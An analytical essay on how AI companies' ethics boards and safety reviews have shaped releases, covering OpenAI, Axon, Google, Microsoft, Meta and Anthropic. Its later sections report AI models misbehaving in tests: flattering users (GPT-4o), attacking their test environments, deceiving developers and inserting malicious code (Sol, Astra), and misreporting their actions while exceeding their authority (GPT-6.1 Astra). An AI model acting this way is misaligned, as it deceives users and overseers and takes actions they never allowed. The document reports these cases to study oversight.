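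Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had prepared for the vote but thought less about what would follow, and had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

The directors looked for an alternative. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, the other directors were more supportive, and it soon failed over practical obstacles. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Her position was a defensible reading of a nonprofit's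 duties, but it gave hundreds of employees no reason to stay.

Murati has since defended her part in Altman's return. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, even though she had told the court about her concerns with his leadership. Toner saw Murati's role differently, testifying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind. Both could be right, since the threat of collapse was real partly because senior people backed Altman.

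The reasons for Altman's dismissal are disputed, though the main events are not. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The conclusion partly fits the former directors' account, because they too said they had lost trust in Altman, but it leaves open whether false statements about safety reviews were among the causes.

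thezvi concludes that the directors' power to dismiss Altman now means very little in practice. The events of 2023 support a narrower conclusion. Those directors tried to remove a popular chief executive, without giving a full explanation, just before employees expected to sell shares. Delaying one model for a month would threaten far fewer people's jobs and savings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may therefore find its power to halt a release easier to use than the power of dismissal.

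### Axon's drones

Axon, the Taser maker, set up its outside AI ethics board in 2018. The board was advisory.

In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a pilot program for a drone armed with a Taser. Police would have used the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible program would need and began work on a public report.

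On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools, as part of a system with live surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed that plan. Its members learned of it shortly before the announcement, asked the company to hold back, and then publicly criticised the decision. They had disagreed about police drones, but they all objected to how Axon had handled the plan for schools.

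Within days, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project and nine members of the board resigned. Sources give different sizes for the board, but the vote was eight to four, so it had at least twelve members at the time, and any smaller figure must refer to another period. If it had exactly twelve, the resignations would have left three.

The evidence is unusually good because both sides issued statements at the time and agreed on the main events. Smith described the school drone as an idea, not a product, and presented the announcement as the start of a public discussion. He also regretted that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Axon had no drone ready to ship, but announcing a product makes it harder for a company to change its mind, and the ethics board existed to give advice before such an announcement.

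If Axon had run the police pilot despite the board's vote, it would have overruled the board within the rules, and the members had prepared for that. Its plan for drones in schools bypassed the board. The plan changed where the drones would fly, who might operate them and how much surveillance they would involve, so the board's work on the police pilot did not cover it. Nine board members accepted that Axon might reject their advice, but not that it could announce a much more controversial use without asking for advice at all.

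The pause shows that Axon's critics had some influence, but it is unclear how much of it came from the resignations, which coincided with the public backlash. Axon later set up a new advisory council and continued to invest in drones. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small indoor drones for police and military use.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI's launch rules called for expert testing, but the testers' impressions could not block a release. OpenAI could therefore release the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite the testers' doubts.

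OpenAI says the people who decided on the launch knew about those doubts. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had also thought the new version seemed off, but that the company gave more weight to the performance figures. OpenAI did not announce the update to users in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI overruled its testers without breaking its own rules. It carried out the required review, and nobody has alleged that staff hid the testers' comments from the people in charge. The mistake was in how the company weighed the different kinds of evidence. Thumbs-up ratings measure whether a person liked an answer, and people often like flattery. The trial with users had the same weakness, so its favourable result did not independently confirm that the update was good. OpenAI also found that the new reward signal had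 weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots and how models mirror their users, but the company had not made that work part of its deployment process. More research would not have helped unless someone turned it into a launch test.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed its launch rules:

- Staff must explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, considering both measurements and testers' impressions.
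- The safety review treats hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the trial with users looks good.
- Some users can choose to try a version early and give feedback before the launch.
- Staff give more weight to hands-on testing, and they evaluate sycophancy directly.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

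Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present the problem as solved. Its account is still fairly credible because it includes embarrassing details the company could have left out, especially the testers' warning. It does not include the test results, the number of testers who objected, or exactly what they wrote.

The second change matters most because, under that rule, OpenAI might have stopped the April update based on the testers' impressions. But OpenAI has not specified how much concern from testers should block a launch. Experienced testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change, and a company that stopped for every complaint would release very little. A manager under pressure to launch could therefore follow the new rule, consider the testers' impressions, and still decide they were too vague to block the launch.

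### Which control would have caught each case

| Case | Type of failure | Control most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Bypass | A release gate on Microsoft's servers that required the joint board's approval |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Misreport to the directors | Decision records that the directors received straight from the joint board |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Alleged misreport to an executive; accounts of a bypass conflict | A written decision, from the lawyer or the joint board, on whether the model needed review |
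| Axon's drones for schools | Bypass | A rule that a new use needs review before the company announces it |
| GPT-4o update | Override within the rules | A requirement to answer testers' objections in writing before launch |

A gate to block the India test would have had to be at Microsoft, which already had a copy of the model. If the problem with the three enhancements was only what Altman, the chief executive, told the directors, a gate would not have helped. The directors would have needed information that did not pass through him, and a one-page list of the joint board's decisions before each meeting would probably have been enough.

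In the case of GPT-4 Turbo, someone told Murati what a lawyer had decided, but the lawyer's own account turned out to differ. With a simple requirement that the lawyer put such a decision in writing, a company would not have to rely on a busy executive being suspicious enough to check.

Software could not have detected Axon's plan for schools, because the company had no product to block. The control has to cover press releases and public commitments, and the staff who write them may not think of themselves as part of a safety process. Requiring a written answer to the testers might not have changed the decision on GPT-4o, but a named person would have had to explain why users' approval outweighed the experts' doubts. While doing so, that person might have noticed that the ratings could not detect flattery.

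Better records might also have changed the events of November 2023. The directors relied on screenshots from a colleague whose identity they wanted to protect, so they could not tell the staff what they knew. They could have cited the joint board's approvals, or the lack of them, without exposing anyone.

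## Cases where boards and review teams were disbanded or absorbed

A company can weaken a review without breaking its own rules by closing the body that carries it out. When it closes an ethics board, its executives lose a source of advice or, less often, a check on their decisions. Closing a review team may leave both the board and the executives without the test results they rely on. An advisory council can close without affecting any release, while even a small group of testers may be very hard to replace, but news reports tend to treat either closure as the end of "ethics" or "safety" at the company.

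### Google's outside council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and then publish a summary.

Two of the appointments drew immediate objections. Kay Coles James led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and employees had protested the year before against Google's work analysing drone footage for the US military. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met. The company said that the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that Google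 would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The argument over membership drew attention away from a larger weakness, which was that the council could not delay a product. Google had not promised to show it products before release, so closing it removed no step from the release process. A council with reviews under way would have been harder to close in nine days, because someone would have had to take them over. Google had also chosen the members itself, without an agreed procedure for removing one. By closing the council, it avoided having to side openly with James or with the employees who objected to her.

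### DeepMind's ethics board and health panel

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for the laboratory's technology. Neither company published the members' names or any decision. Journalists have described one meeting, at SpaceX in 2015, but there is no good public evidence that the board met regularly or reviewed a project. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks and that a council of mostly Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

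Google never announced the end of the original board, so outsiders can't tell when it ended. If a company doesn't publish a board's members, meetings or decisions, the board can lapse without outsiders noticing.

In 2016, DeepMind asked a panel of unpaid public figures to examine its health work with British hospitals, which included Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. The panel had a budget, commissioned outside experts and published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second report, it urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In November 2018, Google announced that the Streams team would move into a new division, Google Health. DeepMind disbanded the panel, saying that a body designed for a British unit would not suit a global business.

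This is a plausible reason for redesigning the panel, but Google could have given the new division a panel of its own. Google was taking direct control of the work, which gave patients and hospitals more reason than before to want an independent opinion. The panel could criticise DeepMind in public, a power most ethics boards lack, but it had no say in whether it was disbanded. At Axon, by contrast, most of the ethics board resigned.

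### Five teams closed between 2023 and 2026

The table covers five teams at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

| Team | Closed | Main work | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Helping product groups apply the company's AI principles | Most moved to other teams in October 2022; Microsoft laid off the rest |
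| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Finding and reducing harms such as unfair treatment by Meta's AI systems | Mostly the generative AI product group, with some to AI infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advice on whether the company and society were ready for AGI | Other teams |
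| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Other teams |

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, but transfers in October 2022 left it with about seven people. The Office of Responsible AI, a separate group, wrote the company's rules. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that a Microsoft vice-president had told the team that the company's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The vice-president also said that more of the ethics work would move into the product teams.

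Microsoft cut the remaining jobs during a round of 10,000 layoffs, losing specialists in how to design a product well. It said it had been adding people accountable for responsible AI in product teams and in the central office. That office, whose staff could require a review, survived and still takes part in Sensitive Use reviews.

Meta said it was splitting up its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, to bring the staff closer to the development of its main products. In *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, a commentary from Tencent's research institute, 波波夫 (2026) argues that the split reduced ethics review at Meta to a rubber stamp and drove its chief ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, to OpenAI. Bakalar moved in August 2025, nearly two years after the split, which fits poorly with the claim that it drove her out. The claim about rubber-stamping may be right, but Meta has not published the reviews that would settle it.

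### OpenAI's closures before summer 2026

None of the three OpenAI teams in the table was responsible for deciding on releases or writing the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team, in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Fortune (2024) reported that the remaining members joined broader research efforts.

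Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The newsletter Obsolete cites an earlier Fortune report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. If so, OpenAI had weakened the team and its research well before the closure.

A company's safety staff can also shrink without any team closing. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo had himself left in April, so the figures are an informal estimate, but a loss of that size would matter more than most reorganisations.

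OpenAI's AGI Readiness team dealt mainly with policy. Fortune (2024) reported that its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company to work with fewer constraints, and that he complained of tightening limits on what he could say in published research. OpenAI then divided the team among other departments. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, though he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

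OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees when the company disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, while Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical description from the company, about making its systems safe and keeping them aligned with human values.

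The Mission Alignment team had seven people, so The Next Web seems to overstate its importance by calling it the successor to Superalignment, to which OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power. Moving those seven people probably changed little in how OpenAI tested its models, but it left the company with nobody whose full-time job was to ask whether its plans still fitted its mission.

### OpenAI in summer 2026

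The changes that summer affected teams closer to release decisions. In July, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes a memo in which Chen explained that the company was training and releasing models faster and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

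aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that Glaese reports to Chen. The staff who measure how dangerous a model is therefore report, through two managers, to the executive in charge of building it.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Losing this team would matter much more to a release than the earlier closures, because it measured the dangerous capabilities that the Safety Advisory Group considers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

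OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom the company now calls its head of safety. Engadget corrected its earlier story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), reporting that the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as the team's head. According to famesystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), Scandinaro had held the post since February and would now focus on the safety of self-improving AI.

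The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, but the disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. Both sides say that different leaders handle different dangers, and Constantin notes that nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether several specialists who report to the same manager, without a head of preparedness, still count as a team.

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams, which covered capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Leadership had also been unstable. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the role of head of preparedness in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier helped lead Meta's Responsible AI team, left the role in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare project.

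SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised the job that December, the duties included developing threat models, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards. A biology specialist can do this for biological risks, but someone still has to make sure that "high risk" means roughly the same thing in biology as in cybersecurity, and look for dangers that belong to neither field. Jain is the obvious person to do this, but also has to run the rest of the safety systems organisation.

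### The ethics lead and other departures

Bakalar joined OpenAI as its AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. A person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had no replacement (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*). OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into their work on models.

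Bakalar had made a similar argument at a conference, saying that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never have a single person as its "moral centre". But Bakalar, whose job was to lead this work, was arguing against leaving everything to an ethicist, which does not imply that a company can do without one. Bakalar's subjects included how people interact with AI, an area that includes emotional dependence on a chatbot. The *Preparedness Framework* does not cover such dependence, so work on it had less formal protection than tests for biological weapons.

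Several other people who had worked on safety left that summer. Achiam announced his departure in July after nearly nine years at the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month. Agarwal had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

Not all of these exits were clearly protests. The Free Press Journal (2026) linked Heidecke's departure to the restructuring rather than to any stated disagreement about safety. Achiam said he had no single reason for leaving and could now pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a leading AI company. Sales and operations executives left at about the same time, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. People who leave a company shortly before its shares go on sale have good reasons to avoid criticizing it, so their public statements may understate any disagreement.

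That autumn, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then published a letter warning that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Even if OpenAI applied its policy correctly, colleagues who could not see the evidence might become more cautious about what they told a board.

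### Whether reviewers should work inside the teams they review

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI gave similar reasons for these changes. Each said that people who work on ethics or safety are more useful close to the people who build the product, an arrangement called embedding.

There is a serious case for embedding safety reviewers in engineering teams. Chen wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A reviewer who is present when engineers choose a reward signal can suggest a different one right away. Once the model is finished, fixing the problem may mean repeating weeks of training, and the company will be much less willing to listen. Embedded reviewers also learn things that rarely reach a written report, such as which tests the engineers distrust.

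According to The Next Web, critics argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than a separate team. The research manager may decide the reviewer's pay and promotion, and is also under pressure to release the model. Constantin objects that the preparedness change leaves no single team with the whole picture. A danger can involve several subjects, and each specialist may consider their own part acceptable.

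The GPT-4o update gives some support to both sides. The researchers studying emotional reliance worked apart from the launch process, and embedding them in it might have turned their work into a launch test in time. But the expert testers were already part of that process and still could not block the release over their doubts.

At Microsoft, embedding seems to have worked reasonably well where a central office could still require a review, as it did for Copilot Health. Microsoft chose to publish that example, so it may not be typical. IBM has a similar system, with focal points in its business units.

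Meta's case is less encouraging. Less than two years after Meta moved its responsible AI staff into product groups, NPR reported that the company planned to automate most of its risk assessments. There is no evidence that the first decision led to the second, and the assessments covered much more than AI. But the plan shows how little outside scrutiny may remain when product teams supply most of the information about their own work.

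The evidence from OpenAI does not clearly favour either arrangement. Its models breached Hugging Face's systems before the reported break-up, when the preparedness team still had a head, so having one was not enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI's August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities came about a week after the reported break-up, and the company slowed its own work as a result. Staff could evidently still produce an unwelcome finding and get the company to act on it.

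However, much of the testing behind that finding would have come before the change, and Astra's danger was mainly in cybersecurity, which had its own specialist leader. A model whose moderate abilities in several areas were dangerous only in combination would be a harder test of the new structure.

A company could mix arrangements by seating reviewers with the engineers but having someone outside the product line set the reviewers' pay and decide whether to dismiss them. It would also need one person with enough time to combine the findings from different subjects properly. This would cost more than full embedding, and some engineers would probably be less frank with a colleague who reported elsewhere.

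### What outsiders can infer from a closure

Companies rarely publish what an ethics board or review team has blocked or changed, so it is hard to tell whether one that closed had been effective. Managers might close a team because it kept delaying launches, because it had never influenced one, or because other staff had learned to do the same work, which would be a success.

The timing of a reorganisation is also weak evidence that a company is neglecting safety. Some coverage drew that conclusion when OpenAI changed its preparedness team soon after the Hugging Face breach, but a company that had just discovered a serious failure would also have good reason to reorganise the people responsible.

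Outsiders can often learn whether anyone still has the job title, whom that person reports to, and whether the specialists stayed. These facts are more informative than a count of departures. For example, they show that OpenAI still has people testing for biological and cyber risks but apparently has no dedicated ethicist. Outsiders can also compare later system cards with earlier ones to see whether the company dropped any tests, though a list of tests gives little idea of how carefully staff ran them or whether anyone could act on a bad result.

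Occasionally a leak shows what a team had recommended. Before Microsoft closed the Ethics and Society team, its staff warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could harm artists by imitating their styles. Microsoft researchers suggested measures such as preventing users from entering the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that the company had not adopted the suggestions when it began public tests. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. To tell whether the team had influenced the release, outsiders would also need to know which changes Microsoft made and when.

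## Evidence that review changes what gets released

A review has changed a release if the company would otherwise have shipped the product sooner, to more people or with fewer protections. Outsiders seldom know what a company planned, so the most useful cases are launches that it had prepared and then delayed, restricted or cancelled. OpenAI did all three within two months in 2026.

### The August slowdown

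OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, so its *Preparedness Framework* required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities.

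The written threshold probably mattered because OpenAI had decided in advance what a result like this would require. Staff did not have to persuade executives from scratch that a dangerous model called for a delay.

But OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. At a security conference in the week of the announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The slowdown therefore began with an accident, and the test results on Astra extended it.

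Sam Altman defended the decision in public. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. He told the newsletter Sources, in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". OpenAI has not published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so it is unclear whether the group persuaded Altman or he would have slowed the work anyway.

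### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

The evidence became much stronger in August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

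OpenAI made several changes before it released Astra on 3 September. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and the refusal rate on its jailbreak tests rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra. It also began monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools for signs that the model was acting without permission. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

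OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and widened general access in steps. It started with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

These changes used computing power and annoyed some customers OpenAI wanted to keep, so they were probably more than a formality. It is less clear how long the review delayed the launch. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its August warning, but it had not announced a launch date before then.

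A review can also change a release without making it safe enough. OpenAI had designed one test around the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

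*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

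### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The institute published those findings on 28 September. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways, as Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems:

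- It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
- It more often exceeded its authority, pressing ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The two faults make each other worse, because a user cannot easily correct an unauthorised action that the model has failed to report.

OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company has not published the test scores or the standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether staff set the standard before seeing the results. Jain described the standard partly as a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and keeping it from giving up at the first obstacle (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1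 Astra release after safety concerns*).

The review team influenced this decision, since the concerns came from researchers who were testing the model. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the final decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, but Jain gave the public explanation.

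Even so, OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is the best public evidence that a review can stop a major release. OpenAI had planned to launch in the following weeks, its own staff found the problem, and it gave up a more capable product. It had earlier released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. Its revised launch rules would call for the decision it made on GPT-6.1, but the company has not said that those rules were the reason.

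OpenAI may have had other reasons to cancel GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so the company would still have a new model to sell. It had also halted some training after another security incident on 20 September, and a public failure by GPT-6.1 would have been especially embarrassing just then. An executive worried mainly about the company's reputation might have made the same decision, but would still have needed the test results, so the review team's work would have mattered either way.

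Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but gives good reasons to doubt that it was one. The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

The cancellation applied to one version of the model. OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults.

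### Welcome, but on whose authority?

Outside researchers mostly approved of the decision but objected to how little they knew about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI had reached it. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the cause in place, so OpenAI would need to show that any improvement held on other tests.

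Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. This limits the comparison, since a carmaker can usually estimate how often a brake will fail.

Other critics thought the decision should not belong to OpenAI. Kate Devlin of King's College London said the decision showed that technology companies, not regulators, still determine what is safe. Jackson credited OpenAI with a sensible choice but pointed out that a competitor might take advantage of the delay. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. One company's internal review does not restrain a rival that ignores its own reviewers, so these critics could be right even if OpenAI's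 procedure was excellent.

### Limited releases at Anthropic and Google

Some companies have responded to a dangerous capability by limiting who may use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for the general public. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts how Anthropic gave the model to a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 40 more organisations joined, and by June the programme covered 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

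The arrangement gave companies that maintain widely used software a chance to look for flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. But its security was imperfect, because according to the same post, members of a group on the chat service Discord worked out the model's web address from Anthropic's naming conventions, with the help of a contractor's access.

Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. The restriction therefore affected who got the model first and what the public later received.

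On 30 September, two days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Google said it would for now release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group. AFP reported the decision in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026).

These releases are harder to attribute to a review than the cancellation of GPT-6.1. A limited launch can be good business because it brings in large customers, attracts publicity and gives the company time to add computing capacity. Google also made its decision after two competitors had restricted their own models, so caution put it at less of a competitive disadvantage. Neither company has publicly identified a board or reviewer who changed an earlier plan.

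### Older cases

DeepMind's release of AlphaFold shows that a review can also make a product more widely available. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps in developing medicines but might conceivably help someone design a harmful protein. DeepMind described the process in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022). The company's Institutional Review Committee weighed the risks and benefits, and DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biosecurity and bioethics.

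In July 2021, DeepMind published the code and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database grew from about 350,000 predicted structures to more than 200 million a year later. The committee seems to have helped DeepMind decide on open access, an influence that a count of its refusals would not show. However, DeepMind's account does not establish what the company would have done without the committee.

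The clearest older examples are refusals to sell to individual customers. In April 2019, Reuters reported that Microsoft had turned down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company concluded that the system would wrongly single out women and minorities too often, because most of the faces in its training data were white and male. Microsoft also refused to supply facial recognition for cameras across the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House rated as not free.

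A second Reuters investigation, in September 2021, described decisions by review panels at three companies. Google's cloud division had spent weeks discussing a financial firm's request for AI to help decide who gets a loan, then declined because the system could repeat racial and gender biases. IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. Microsoft had approved software that imitates a person's voice but restricted its use and required the speaker's consent.

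Here the panels themselves apparently changed the outcome, and most of their members were executives or other senior staff. The reporters relied heavily on interviews with the companies' ethics leaders, who had reason to present the panels as effective. Refusing one customer is also much cheaper than cancelling a flagship model.

| Case | What changed | Who is known to have influenced it | Who made the final decision |
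|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, August 2026 | Slower development | Staff and experts who tested the model; the framework's threshold | Not disclosed; Altman defended it publicly |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Stronger safeguards, staged access | Staff who tested the model and its safeguards | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | Researchers who tested the model | Not disclosed |
| Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations only | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
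| Gemini 4 Argon | No general release for now | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AlphaFold | Open release after consultation | Review committee and outside experts | DeepMind's leadership, presumably |
| Google's lending project | No contract | Internal review panel | The same panel, according to Reuters |

### What researchers have found

Studies of ethics review rely mainly on what the people involved tell researchers. The most useful numbers come from *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated a Stanford board that reviewed applications for AI research grants. Applicants had to describe how their project could harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines then commented and could ask for changes. The university withheld the grant money until the applicant had completed the process, so the review worked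 much like a required sign-off before release.

The board handled 41 proposals in its first year. All the researchers who answered the survey said they would submit another project to it, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their research. These percentages are consistent with 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%, so the true share could be a minority or a large majority.

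The result is encouraging because the board apparently changed projects without having to reject them. But the researchers were judging their own work, and some may have wanted to be polite about colleagues who controlled access to their funding. There was also no comparison group, so applicants might have made many of the same changes if they had only had to write a page about possible harms, without a panel. Research grants also differ greatly from commercial launches, since a professor who adjusts a proposal does not usually delay a product that has already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

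Interviews with company employees are less hopeful. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their name for employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley technology companies. They found that three common beliefs shaped the work: that talented engineers can be trusted to judge for themselves, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market should decide what gets built. Ethics staff could make progress when their proposals fitted these beliefs, but had trouble when the right answer was to build nothing.

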